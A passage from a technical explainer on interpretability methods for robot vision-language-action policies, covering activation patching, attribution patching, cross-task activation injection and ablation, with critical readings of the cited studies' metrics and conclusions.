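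Goyal also lists homogeneous layers. The action module of GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, alternates between two kinds of layer, and only every fourth layer receives information from the instruction's text. If a patch has a large effect at one layer and almost none at the next, the way the engineers connected the layers may alone explain the difference.

Activation patching handles these differences better than the logit lens because it requires only two comparable runs and a way to score the action, though that score must suit a moving arm.

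### Measuring how far the arm's path shifts

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* uses a score based on the path of the robot's hand. The researchers studied π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, a related VLA trained on real demonstrations. They converted each action chunk into a list of hand positions and compared three paths: the recipient's original path $\tau_{\mathrm{o}}$, the path after the patch $\tau_{\mathrm{patch}}$, and a reference path $\tau_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which the policy produces in the same scene when the instruction names the other object. The normalised trajectory shift is

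$$E = \frac{\langle \tau_{\mathrm{patch}} - \tau_{\mathrm{o}},\; \tau_{\mathrm{ref}} - \tau_{\mathrm{o}} \rangle}{\lVert \tau_{\mathrm{ref}} - \tau_{\mathrm{o}} \rVert^2}.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which picks out the part of the shift that points towards the reference path. $E$ is 0 if the patch has no effect in that direction and 1 if it moves the whole path to the reference. For example, if the original path leads to the apple and the reference path to the banana, a patch that moves every point a third of the way from the original path to the reference gives $E = 1/3$.

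A patch that only raises the hand could give $E = 0$, even though the movement has changed. To check for this, the researchers also measured displacement in any direction, and the same layers stood out. Both measures use only the hand's position, so neither captures finger movement.

An average of $E$ over many runs can also be ambiguous. A value of 0.5 might mean that half the runs switched completely to the banana, or that every run ended up halfway between the two objects, where there is nothing to grasp. A large average shows that the patched activation influences the reach, but not that the robot would have picked up the other object.

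### Separating the scene, the object and the location

Even a patch that sends the hand to the banana can be hard to interpret. The copied activation may have carried the identity of the requested object ("banana"), or it may have carried a location ("on the right"). It could also have carried the layout of the scene, meaning which object is on which side. The researchers call these semantic, geometric and visual information. In their causal model, the target location $G$ follows from the layout $V$ and the requested object $S$:

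$$G = V(S).$$

To tell them apart, the researchers used three comparisons. The recipient run is always the same, with the apple on the left, the banana on the right and a request for the apple. Only the donor run differs:

- In comparison A, the objects have swapped places and the instruction asks for the banana. The requested object is different, but the target is still on the left.
- In comparison B, the scene stays the same and the instruction asks for the banana, so the target is on the right.
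- In comparison C, the objects have swapped places and the instruction still asks for the apple, so the target is again on the right.

Each kind of information predicts a different pattern of reaches:

| If the patch copies... | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the layout (visual) | right | left | right |
| the requested object (semantic) | right | right | left |
| the target location (geometric) | left | right | right |

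In comparison A, both runs aim left, so copying the target location changes nothing. Copying the donor's layout makes the policy reach right, where the apple was in the donor's scene. Copying the requested object also makes it reach right, because the banana is on the right in the recipient's scene. If one of these three descriptions fits, a patch that shifts the reach in B and C but not in A must have carried the target location.

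The researchers photographed 13 pairs of household objects in both arrangements. Each comparison used 52 combinations of donor and recipient, each repeated with eight noise samples, which gave 416 results for every layer and group of tokens they patched in the vision-language model.

In the early layers, patching the image tokens had the effect predicted for the layout. The wrist camera dominated in π0.5 and MolmoBot, and the external camera dominated in MolmoAct2. Patching the word for the object in the early layers changed which object the arm reached for. For example, the activation for "banana" from a scene with the banana on the left could send the arm to the banana on the right, so the patch had not merely copied a location.

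In later layers, patches to the text tokens matched the pattern for the target location. This is clearest in comparison C, where both runs have the same words, so the text tokens can differ only in what the network has added from the images. At layer 18 of MolmoAct2, four tokens accounted for 89% of the effect of patching all the text: the object's name, the full stop after the task, the "The" that follows it, and a "the" in a later phrase about the robot's state. Patching only the object's name would have missed part of this effect.

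The three policies do not all store the target location in the same places. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, image tokens cannot take in information from the instruction, which comes after them, so patching the image tokens has no effect in comparison B, where the images are identical. π0.5 lets images and text exchange information in both directions, and patching its image tokens in the middle layers redirects the arm. Searching only the text tokens would therefore miss some of the information about the target location in π0.5.

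These patches show where inserting each kind of information changes the reach, but not that the information exists nowhere else. The researchers also point out that what they call a location may be an actual coordinate or a plan for a particular movement. This ambiguity matters when investigating a missed grasp, because a correct coordinate can still lead to a bad plan.

### The layers that feed the action expert

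The researchers next patched the connections that carry the vision-language model's activations to the action expert. MolmoBot has 36 of these connections, one for each layer, and π0.5 has 18. Patching a connection changes only what one part of the expert receives from the vision-language model, not the vision-language model's own computation.

A few neighbouring connections produced most of the effect. In MolmoBot, patching the connection from layer 24 alone gave an $E$ of more than 0.5, averaged over comparisons B and C, and patching three connections centred on it gave nearly 0.7. In π0.5, the best single connection gave just over 0.35 and the best group of three gave more than 0.7. The effect was weaker in MolmoAct2, at nearly 0.3 for one connection and just over 0.4 for three.

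In comparison A, no connection or group of three in any policy shifted the reach by more than 0.022, which fits the geometric pattern. However, such a patch replaces all tokens, so it could have copied both the layout and the requested object. The expert would then have worked out the donor's target, which here is the same as the recipient's. To rule this out, the researchers patched the image tokens, the noun and the text separately in the corresponding layers of the vision-language model. The shift stayed within 0.05 in comparison A, while these layers produced shifts of 0.42 to 0.88 in B and C. The vision-language model seems to have already combined the scene and the request into a location by these layers.

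When the researchers patched every connection except the strongest one or three, the effect fell a lot but was still appreciable. A fault could therefore bypass the band and reach the action expert through the weaker connections, even though each does little on its own.

### Removing the other connections

Patching showed where information about the target enters the action expert, but only for single decisions. To test whether this narrow band of layers is enough for complete tasks, the researchers trained a version of MolmoBot with only 3 of the 36 connections, those from layers 23 to 25. On 3,000 simulated episodes, divided equally between picking up an object, placing it in or on something, and placing it next to something, this version succeeded in 46.7% and the released policy in 46.9%. The reduced version also needed 33% less computation, partly because the last layers of the vision-language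 model had become unnecessary.

An attempt at either placing task counted as a success if the robot reached the goal at any moment. Requiring the object to be in the right place at the end lowers both policies' averages to about 42%, so they remain level. The policies differ more on individual tasks. Success at picking up fell from 62.0% to 57.7%, while success at both placing tasks rose by about two points.

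As a control, the researchers kept only the released policy's connection from layer 12 and trained the policy for another 50,000 steps. It succeeded in 17.8% of episodes, compared with 44.5% when they did the same with layer 24, so the choice of connection matters. But layer 12 comes much earlier in the network, quite possibly before the target location is available. A control with a later layer, such as layer 30, would show whether the connection has to come from layers 23 to 25 or whether any sufficiently late layer would work.

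Training also complicates the causal conclusion, because a policy trained with only three connections can learn to send everything it needs through them. Its success shows that three connections are enough for a policy trained that way, but not that the released policy ignores the other 33. The patches outside the band suggest that the released policy uses at least some of them.

The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a real robot, training one version with all 18 layers connected and another with only layers 14 to 16 connected. The restricted version succeeded in 67 of 100 trials and the full version in 64, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.77$). The results again varied by task. The restricted version put a marker in a mug in 10 of 20 trials, compared with 15 for the full version, and put a mug in a bin in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 3. There were too few trials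 of each task to distinguish a real difference from chance.

Successful trials were faster with the restricted version, averaging 26.5 seconds across tasks instead of 34.9. The saving in computation was too small to explain this, so the robot must have moved differently. Two policies can therefore succeed equally often without behaving in the same way. The researchers suspect that the restricted policy is less prone to overfitting.

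### Why the first step may not explain a bad grasp

All of the patching took place at the first time step of an episode. At that point, the robot is in the same position in both runs and both objects are visible, so it is easy to create inputs that differ in only one respect. Later, the hand may block the view, and the arm will be in different places in two runs with different targets. Copying an activation between those runs would mix up the effects of the target and the arm's position.

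But the gripper that closes short of the bowl fails later, when the hand is already nearby. Patches at the first step can show whether the policy has chosen the right object and a roughly correct location, but not why the fingers close too soon. The score also doesn't measure when the fingers close, so a patch that delayed the closing command without moving the hand would give $E = 0$.

The researchers argue that the complete episodes partly make up for this. Their restricted policies also grasped, placed and stacked objects, and the researchers would have expected more failures if the later phases depended on quite different connections. This is good evidence that the narrow band can carry the information a grasp requires, but weaker evidence about the original policies, because training may have moved information into the band. It is also little help in finding where a bad grasp begins,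 since a policy can receive the right information through the right connection and still close its fingers early.

In a simulator, an investigator could apply the same procedure to the grasp. The recipient would be the observation from which the policy computes the early closing command. The donor would show the hand in the same position but the bowl further away, and the investigator would need to check that the policy keeps the gripper open in the donor run. The score would have to include the gripper command. If copying the bowl's estimated location from the donor kept the gripper open in the recipient run, the decision to close would depend on that estimate, and a misjudged position would be a plausible cause of the early grasp. If copying the location had no effect but a patch inside the action expert did, it would be more likely that the policy decided to close too early for a reason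 other than a misjudged position.

### A cheaper approximation

Exact patching needs a separate run for every place tested. The study of the three VLAs took more than 775,000 patches, though it mostly tested whole layers and groups of tokens. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from one ordinary run on each input and one backward pass. The backward pass is the calculation that training uses to find how a score depends on each number in the network.

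Let $M$ be the score, such as the error in the predicted action, and let $a$ be an activation in the recipient run. The donor run has the activation $a'$ at the same place. The estimated effect of the patch is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)^{\top} \nabla_a M.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the full difference in activation between the two runs, treating the rate as constant. This works well if the response is nearly linear. It can fail badly near a threshold, where a tiny change does nothing but a complete swap changes the action.

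Results from language models are a reason for caution about this approximation. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), it correlated only weakly with exact patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). *AtP* (2024) identifies cases where the approximation misses important components, such as when a network already directs nearly all its attention to one token, so a small change has almost no effect.

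Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. With $\delta = a' - a$, the largest missing term is usually

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. They divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A value near zero is reassuring, but at around one the missing term can be as large as the estimate and may even reverse its sign. Calculating the term takes about three times as long as an ordinary backward pass.

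### How two policies respond to changed instructions

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi used both kinds of patching to find where instructions influence the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks and altered the instruction in one of five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing a word with a more general term (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that was not in the scene, or deleting the instruction.

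Here the recipient run had the altered instruction and the donor run had the original one. The researchers copied the donor run's activation into the recipient run, one layer of the action expert at a time, and measured the change in the flow-matching error. This error is the gap between the direction the expert predicts and the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstrated movement. If the donor run's activation helps, the error should fall.

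Both policies reacted little to more general wording or missing objects, strongly to a deleted instruction, and most strongly to a reversed direction. In GR00T N1.7, most of the effect occurred in roughly the first ten layers, in a repeating pattern that matched the layers where language enters. In π0.5, the effects appeared in the earliest layers and some later ones. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between these patterns and architecture as a hypothesis, since the two policies differ in many other ways.

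For GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction barely changed the overall pattern of similarity between internal activations, yet it had some of the largest effects on the action. An investigator who looked for the biggest internal change could therefore easily overlook one that strongly affected the action.

The policies react strongly to directions but may not understand them. The researchers always measured the error against the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right plate, a policy that correctly heads for the right plate will have a large error, and so will one that gets confused. No robot carried out the actions, so the results can't distinguish the two cases.

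The weak reaction to missing objects may partly reflect the choice of tasks. In LIBERO-Long, as in LIBERO-Object, the scene reveals the task. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy without instructions succeeded in 86.0% of these tasks, compared with 92.0% for the full version. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes a similar reliance on the scene in several VLAs, which often carried out a familiar task when given a new instruction in a familiar scene.

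This also explains why the noun can matter much more in the apple-and-banana scenes than in LIBERO-Long. In the apple-and-banana scenes, both objects were on the table and the choice between them depended on the word. In LIBERO-Long, the substitute object was absent and the scene already indicated the task. π0.5 had also received extra training on these ten tasks, which may have made it less sensitive to the words.

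The comparison between the two kinds of patching is perhaps the most useful result for debugging. Attribution patching agreed closely with exact patching for GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but for π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching estimated the effect of reversing a direction at between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but exact patching found a strongly negative effect. Any conclusion about π0.5 that depends only on attribution patching is therefore doubtful, including the finding that π0.5 reacts slightly more to changed verbs than to changed nouns.

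It may be possible to correct such errors with little extra compute. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) patches a small sample of components exactly, calculates the median error of the approximation and adjusts all the remaining estimates by that amount. It uses the rest of the compute budget for exact measurements of the components with the largest estimated effects. On one language model, this reduced the error by 17 to 26% compared with using the whole budget on such components. The adjustment helps when most errors have the same sign, as they did in those four layers of π0.5, but the tests covered only language models.

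For a single bad decision, the approximation is often unnecessary. The action expert in π0.5 has 18 layers, so patching each whole layer takes 18 extra runs for each input pair and noise sample. The approximation is more useful for testing thousands of individual tokens or neurons, though it is still sensible to check the most suspicious ones, and a random sample of the rest, with exact patches.

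## Replaying internal activations through a whole rollout

Patching an activation at one decision can show that it influences where the robot's hand starts to go, but not what the robot does after that. Grant and colleagues repeat the patch at every step of a rollout, a method they call activation injection. They use it to test whether a vision-language-action model (VLA) looks for the object named in the instruction or replays a movement to where that object stood during training.

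### Overwriting the activations at every step

The donor is a successful rollout of one task, A, and the recipient is a rollout of another task, B. The method has four steps:

1. Run the policy on task A and record the activations at the chosen layers throughout.
2. Start task B, with its own scene and its own instruction.
3. At each step of task B, overwrite the activations at those layers with the ones from the same step of task A, and let the robot carry out the resulting action.
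4. Compare the robot's actions with those from ordinary runs of both tasks.

If $H_t^{A,(\ell)}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and step $t$ of task A, the third step is

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)} \quad \text{for every chosen layer } \ell.$$

If task B lasts longer than the recording, the injection stops and the policy continues on its own. This happened in fewer than 5% of episodes.

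In the main experiment on π0.5, Grant and colleagues overwrote the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (layers 16 and 17, counting from 0). The expert has one token for each of the 50 actions in a chunk, and the injection replaces the activations for all 50. They reasoned that if these activations represented the task itself, such as "pick up the cup", the policy would find the right object in the new scene. If the activations represented a path to a fixed place, the hand would go to where the object had been in the old scene.

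### The override rate

To score an injected rollout, the researchers ask whether each action $a_t^{\mathrm{inj}}$ is more like the donor's action $a_t^A$ or more like the action $a_t^B$ from an ordinary run of task B. They measure similarity by the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\mathrm{inj}}, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t^{\mathrm{inj}}, a_t^B).$$

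A positive $\Delta_t$ favours the donor. Values between −0.05 and 0.05 count as ties, and the override rate leaves them out:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big].$$

The formula refers to steps, but the published sample sizes and confidence intervals count episodes.

Leaving out ties is reasonable when two tasks begin with the same movement, since those steps cannot favour either task. But it can make a weak effect look strong. If 60% of the comparisons are ties and the rest favour the donor, the override rate is 100%, even though only 40% of all comparisons favour the donor. Grant and colleagues therefore also report a tie-inclusive rate, the share of all comparisons in which $\Delta_t$ is above zero.

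### Results for five policies

Besides π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, the researchers tested three VLAs: X-VLA (about a billion parameters), SmolVLA (450 million), and GR00T N1.5 (an earlier version of GR00T N1.7).

| Policy | Override rate without ties | Tie-inclusive rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (different measure) |
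| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Only π0.5 has a rate near 100% regardless of how ties are treated. Grant and colleagues reported 99.8% for X-VLA in a version submitted to NeurIPS 2026, but that rate excludes the 60% of comparisons that were ties. Together, this rate and the one that includes ties imply that hardly any of the ties leaned towards the donor.

Ties do not explain the gap for GR00T N1.5, since they make up only 5.6% of its comparisons. The 57.0% figure comes from comparing complete action vectors, and the 6.7% figure from comparing hand velocity. Hand velocity is closer to what an onlooker would see, and by that measure the robot almost never followed the donor's movement. Excluding ties, the result also varied by suite, from 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal to 33.3% on LIBERO-Long.

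The 52.1% for SmolVLA averages the results of injecting into its action expert (78.6%) and into its vision-language model (25.6%). The expert figure is the one to compare with π0.5. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to its design, which alternates between the layers of the two parts. However, the injection was also weaker. For technical reasons, it replaced only what one component of each layer adds to the residual stream, whereas in the other policies it replaced the running total. On MetaWorld, a separate set of 50 simulated tasks, SmolVLA's rate was 12.4%.

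A high override rate means that the robot's actions pointed roughly the same way as the donor's, not that the robot completed task A. For 338 of the π0.5 episodes, the researchers also compared the whole path of the hand, using a method that allows for differences in speed. The path was closer to the donor's in 90.7% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal and 86.4% on LIBERO-Spatial. On LIBERO-Long it was closer in only 45.8%, even though the step-by-step score there was 95.8%. Grant and colleagues attribute the disagreement to rollouts that ended early. LIBERO-Long contributed only 24 episodes, so the 45.8% figure is imprecise in any case.

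The 99.6% figure has another problem. Grant and colleagues describe cross-task injection as a transfer between different scenes, but 1,614 of what appear to be 1,968 episodes come from LIBERO-Goal. All ten tasks in that suite share one scene, so the donor's object is also in the recipient's scene, in nearly the same place. A robot that reaches there could be locating the object or returning to a memorised position.

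### What the controls rule out

The effect depends on the content of the recording. Any large disturbance might make a policy fall back on some familiar movement, so a control test injected random directions, scaled to the same size as the donor's activations, into the same two layers of π0.5. Over 50 episodes, the override rate was 50%, which is chance level, and the robot never completed its task. A second test with 200 episodes gave 45.5%. With no injection, the rate was 2% or less in most tests.

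The donor's activations were also far from normal for the recipient task. At layer 16, after adjusting for natural spread, they were about two and a half times as far from the centre of ordinary activations as other ordinary activations were. The random directions were at least as far away but did not produce the donor's movements, so distance alone cannot explain the override.

Another control shows that the score is coarse. Shuffling the steps of the recording lowered the override rate only from 100% to 87%, with 54 episodes in each condition. On three other versions of π0.5, the rate fell to between roughly 70% and 83%. A shuffled recording cannot produce an orderly reach, grasp and release, so a policy can score highly because its actions generally resemble the donor's, even if it doesn't perform the donor's task.

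In a further test, the researchers mixed the two sets of activations in varying proportions,

$$h = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\mathrm{live}} + \alpha\, h_{\mathrm{donor}},$$

with 35 episodes for each value of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the actions in only four episodes resembled the donor's, but success at task B had already fallen from 34 episodes to 19. At $\alpha = 0.5$, 34 episodes resembled the donor's and three succeeded at task B. Grant and colleagues conclude that the injected activations pull the movement gradually towards the donor's, and that the policy does not switch from one complete program to the other.

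### Replaying activations or replaying actions

In the π0.5 expert, layer 17 is followed almost only by a final conversion of activations into movement. The injection at layer 17 replaces everything that enters this conversion, so the images and instruction of task B cannot affect the result. Overwriting layer 16 as well makes no difference, because the injection replaces whatever layer 17 computes from it.

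The flow-matching formula makes this precise, because a finished chunk is the starting noise $\epsilon$ plus the sum of the expert's steps. In the donor run, the steps therefore add up to $A_{\mathrm{donor}} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{donor}}$. The injection forces the recipient run to take exactly the same steps from its own noise:

$$A_{\mathrm{inj}} = \epsilon_{\mathrm{recipient}} + (A_{\mathrm{donor}} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{donor}}) = A_{\mathrm{donor}} + (\epsilon_{\mathrm{recipient}} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{donor}}).$$

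If both runs start from the same noise, the result is the donor's action. Grant and colleagues give this formula in an appendix and confirm it in simulation, where the same noise reproduced the donor's action exactly. With fresh noise, the errors in two attempts were 2.18 and 3.73, both larger than the action's own size of 1.03.

The simulated experiments used fresh noise, so their results contain this error. The researchers point out that the score compares directions over a whole episode, and it evidently remained usable despite the error. The noise may explain why the actions in the mixing test resembled the donor's less at full strength (an average cosine of 0.55) than at half strength (0.71). At half strength, the expert can still correct for its own starting noise.

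Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy contains a "coordinate-bound motor program", meaning a stored movement tied to positions in the workspace. The main experiment can't establish this. The robot didn't respond to the new scene because the injection prevented the scene from affecting the motor commands. Replaying the donor's recorded commands with the policy switched off would also send the arm to the old location. In LIBERO each action is a small displacement of the hand, so the same commands from the same starting position lead to the same place.

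The controls don't rule out playback, because playback would pass them too. It would beat random directions and work equally well however much data the policy had learned from. The override rate was in fact 54 out of 54 each time, with π0.5 trained on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations of LIBERO-Goal. The 99.6% is a good example of the misleadingly plausible numbers that *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns about.

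A partial injection lets the policy respond more to the scene. In one test, the researchers replaced only 20 of the 1,024 numbers in each layer-17 activation, choosing those that best distinguished between goals. The robot still completed task B in every run for three of the five task pairs and in 67% of runs for a fourth. Although these numbers help identify the goal, copying them from another task didn't redirect the robot.

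These results don't rule out that VLAs memorise movements. There is direct evidence that some do, because policies running without any injection failed when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects. Grant and colleagues report a result that also suggests memorisation. On one LIBERO-Long task, π0.5 failed with all of 25 consecutive random seeds but succeeded with 23 and 20 out of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. They attribute the failures to a particular layout of the objects.

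### The trials on a real arm

The researchers repeated the injection on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They trained π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and the policy succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. They then injected recordings from each of two tasks into the other. This time they reused the donor's noise, because with fresh noise the override was weak and the gripper commands were too large.

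The arm performed the donor's task in all 26 trials in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without an injection or with a random one. In all eight failed trials, the arm first reached for the donor's target and went wrong only after the gripper failed to hold a soft toy.

In another 50 trials, the researchers moved the donor's object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. The arm went to the recorded position every time. It picked up any other block that was there, and if the spot was empty, the gripper closed on nothing. When two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. Even a displacement of about a centimetre made the grasp fail.

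These results are what we would expect from playback, especially with matched noise. The most informative trials are the ones without injection, in which the policy received the donor task's instruction, ran normally, and reached the displaced object. So this policy did use its cameras to find the object, at least for displacements of this size, and the fixed location came from the recording. Grant and colleagues also attribute the locking to coordinates to the injected program.

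After a recording ended and the policy resumed control, the arm repeated fragments of its training tasks at the positions where the policy had learned them, which suggests that the policy itself had memorised movements. But the robot was in an unusual situation by then, and the researchers do not report how often this happened. Playing back the saved motor commands directly would be a useful further control. If the arm behaved identically, the injection would have revealed nothing about the network that was not already in the commands.

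It is also unclear whether the movement is tied to absolute positions in the workspace or to the scene as a whole, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. Shifting or rotating the entire simulated scene would distinguish these possibilities, but they did not run this test.

### Empty and wrong instructions

The researchers also changed only the instruction, without altering the network. They tried an empty instruction, a negated one ("Don't pick up X"), a command about movement ("Move slowly"), one naming a different object, and a change of instruction partway through.

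Grant and colleagues have changed their account of π0.5 considerably between versions. In a workshop abstract from April 2026, they reported that success stayed at its normal level with empty instructions and concluded that the policies read language but did not use it. The version submitted to NeurIPS had inconsistent results. One table listed π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Goal as 80% with an empty instruction and 83% with the correct one, while another listed 0% with an empty instruction.

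In the latest version, from November 2026, Grant and colleagues report 500 rollouts per suite with an empty instruction. Success was 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal, where it is normally 93.2%. It was 31.6% on LIBERO-Object, 55.0% on LIBERO-Spatial and 56.6% on LIBERO-Long, compared with normal rates of 86 to 93%. A separate batch of 50 rollouts per suite gave similar results on the first three suites. These figures reverse the original claim for π0.5 and are the ones to use.

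The drop on LIBERO-Object is surprising because the scene already reveals the task and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed an instruction there. Without an instruction, X-VLA still succeeded in 60% of rollouts, but π0.5's success rate fell by 56 percentage points. π0.5 may use the words even when they are redundant, or an empty instruction may be so unlike its training data that it disrupts the policy in other ways. A wrong but normal-looking instruction avoids the second problem. When π0.5 received the instruction for another LIBERO-Goal task, its success rate on the original task fell from 91.5% to zero.

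Grant and colleagues also report that changing only the object's name had no statistically detectable effect on the hand's final position. They conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to get started but does not use it to decide where to go. This is hard to reconcile with LIBERO-Goal, where the same policy completes ten different tasks in one scene and can tell them apart only by the instruction. It may do so partly from other words in the instruction. The comparison on LIBERO-Spatial also had only 60 episodes, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

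### Restoring the goal in the vision-language model

Grant and colleagues tested whether internal activations could replace a missing instruction. They recorded the activations of π0.5's vision-language model in runs with the correct instruction and injected them into runs with an empty one. Success rose from 6% to 80% on LIBERO-Goal, from 22% to 70% on LIBERO-Object, and from 62% to 78% on LIBERO-Spatial, though the last increase could be chance with 50 runs per condition. They present this as evidence that vision dominates, but the injection may have restored the instruction along with the image, because the recordings came from runs with the correct instruction and π0.5's image tokens take in information from the text.

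A more selective experiment gives a clearer answer. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, so that every other token kept its place. They then edited only the instruction tokens, at a single layer of the vision-language model, in one of three ways:

- A patch replaces the tokens' activations with their averages under the true instruction.
- A per-position gap adds, at each token, the average difference between the true instruction and the filler.
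- A single direction adds the same vector at every token, derived from the average of those differences.

On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes with the filler and in 139 with the true instruction. The patch raised the count to 137. Adding a single direction at layer 2 raised it to 113, while a random direction of the same size gave 6 and the edit from a different task gave 2.

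The per-position gap worked on three other policies, raising successes from 3 to 93 out of 100 on GR00T N1.5, from 2 to 50 out of 90 on X-VLA, and from 0 to 26 out of 50 on SmolVLA. It did not work on OpenVLA-OFT, which completed 8 of 30 episodes with the edit and 6 without it. The single direction failed completely on SmolVLA, so the policies do not all represent the goal the same way.

These results are better causal evidence than the override rate. The edit comes early in the network, and everything after it still responds to the live images. To succeed, the robot has to complete the task in the simulator, which takes more than moving in roughly the right direction. The researchers found the effective layers of π0.5 only after a first attempt at layers 9 and 13 failed, but the gap between 113 and 6 is too large to be due to chance.

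The edits show that a signal in the vision-language model can select the goal, but not whether the rest of the network then locates the object or carries out a memorised movement. Either would succeed, because the recordings came from the same scene. Repeating the edits with the objects moved would distinguish the two. The edits were also tested only with the instruction missing, not with a contradictory one present.

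### Using the difference between the two parts

When Grant and colleagues injected activations from the wrong task into π0.5's action expert, the arm reached for the wrong place. When they injected them into the vision-language model, the arm stalled until time ran out. They draw from this a diagnostic rule that a confident movement to the wrong place suggests a fault in the expert, while a failure to commit to any movement suggests a fault in the vision-language model.

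The rule infers a cause from its effect, but the same effect can have other causes. In the apple-and-banana experiments, patching what π0.5's expert receives from the vision-language model moved the reach most of the way to the other object. So if the vision-language model picks out the wrong object, the robot could reach confidently to the wrong place even when the expert is sound. Stalling could also mean that the injected activations did not fit the live scene, rather than that a faulty goal makes a robot hesitate.

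Activation injection is more useful for debugging if the investigator tries it at different points in the network. Suppose the policy whose gripper closes short of the bowl has also grasped the bowl successfully from the same starting position. Injecting the successful run's activations at the last layer, with matched noise, amounts to replaying that run's motor commands. If the arm still misses, the fault is probably in the robot or its settings, such as commands that reach the motors late. If the arm grasps the bowl, the policy's commands were at fault in the failed run.

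The investigator can then inject only the vision-language model's activations and leave the expert running. A successful grasp would suggest that the fault lay in what the expert received, such as a misjudged position. If the gripper still closed early, the expert would be the most likely cause. This second test depends on how closely the recording matches the live scene, so it becomes less reliable as the two runs diverge.

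## Removing parts of the network

Patching in activations from another run shows what a part of the network can make a robot do. Ablation tests whether the policy depends on that part by removing it and seeing what stops working. Unlike patching, ablation doesn't always need a donor run. But a trained network has no built-in way to run without one of its parts, so the investigator has to put something in its place, and the choice of replacement can determine the result.

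### What takes the place of the removed part

Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and has nothing to do with the bowl. Setting the unit to zero could ruin the grasp, because later layers have learned to rely on values in this range. Setting it to 5 would change almost nothing and correctly show that the policy doesn't need the unit to vary.

Replacing a unit's value with its average can also mislead. If a unit is −1 when the target is on the left and +1 when it is on the right, its average is 0, a value it never takes, and the arm may reach between the two objects. A value from another run is one the unit does take, but it can contradict the rest of the network, for example by indicating that the hand holds the bowl while the cameras show an empty gripper.

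Each of these replacements can create an off-distribution activation, an internal state that no real sequence of observations would produce. If the policy then fails, it may have needed what the investigator removed, or the replacement may have disrupted it. Blocking attention and suppressing a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) carry the same risk.

| Method | Question it answers | Source of off-distribution activations |
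|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Does the policy work if this part contributes nothing? | Zero may be far outside the usual range |
| Set to the mean | Does the policy need this part to vary? | The mean may be a value that never occurs |
| Use a value from another run | Does the difference between the two runs matter here? | The value may contradict other activations |
| Block attention | Do some tokens need direct access to others? | The remaining tokens get too much weight |
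| Suppress an SAE feature | Does the policy depend on this direction? | Features that normally occur with it stay on |

An investigator can measure how unusual an activation $h$ is with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of a sample of ordinary activations and $\Sigma$ describes their spread in each direction. A small departure counts heavily in a direction that hardly ever varies.

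Whether an injected activation counts as unusual depends on which activations it is compared with. When Grant and colleagues injected activations from other tasks into layer 17 of π0.5's action expert, only 6.5% fell within the range that covers 95% of the reference sample. After they added those other tasks to the sample, the share rose to 38.9%. Many of the injected activations were therefore unusual for the original reference tasks but not for the policy.

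### Zeroing a whole layer

Grant and colleagues also set the output of one layer at a time to zero. X-VLA failed in every episode whichever of its 24 layers they zeroed, and so did GR00T N1.5 with any of the 16 layers of its action module. With one layer of its action expert zeroed, SmolVLA still succeeded in 71.0% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal, compared with 74.8% normally, and in 19.2% on LIBERO-Long, compared with 41.2%.

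These figures seem to show that X-VLA needs every layer and SmolVLA can spare most of them, but the researchers removed different things from the two policies. Each layer $\ell$ adds its output $f_\ell$ to the residual stream:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell).$$

Grant and colleagues zeroed the running total $h_{\ell+1}$ in X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, which also erased everything that earlier layers had added, so even a layer that contributed nothing would look essential. In SmolVLA, they zeroed only the part of $f_\ell$ that they had replaced in the injection experiments, which left the running total in place. They acknowledge the difference and treat the complete failures as upper bounds on a layer's importance. Zeroing only $f_\ell$ in every policy would allow a fair comparison.

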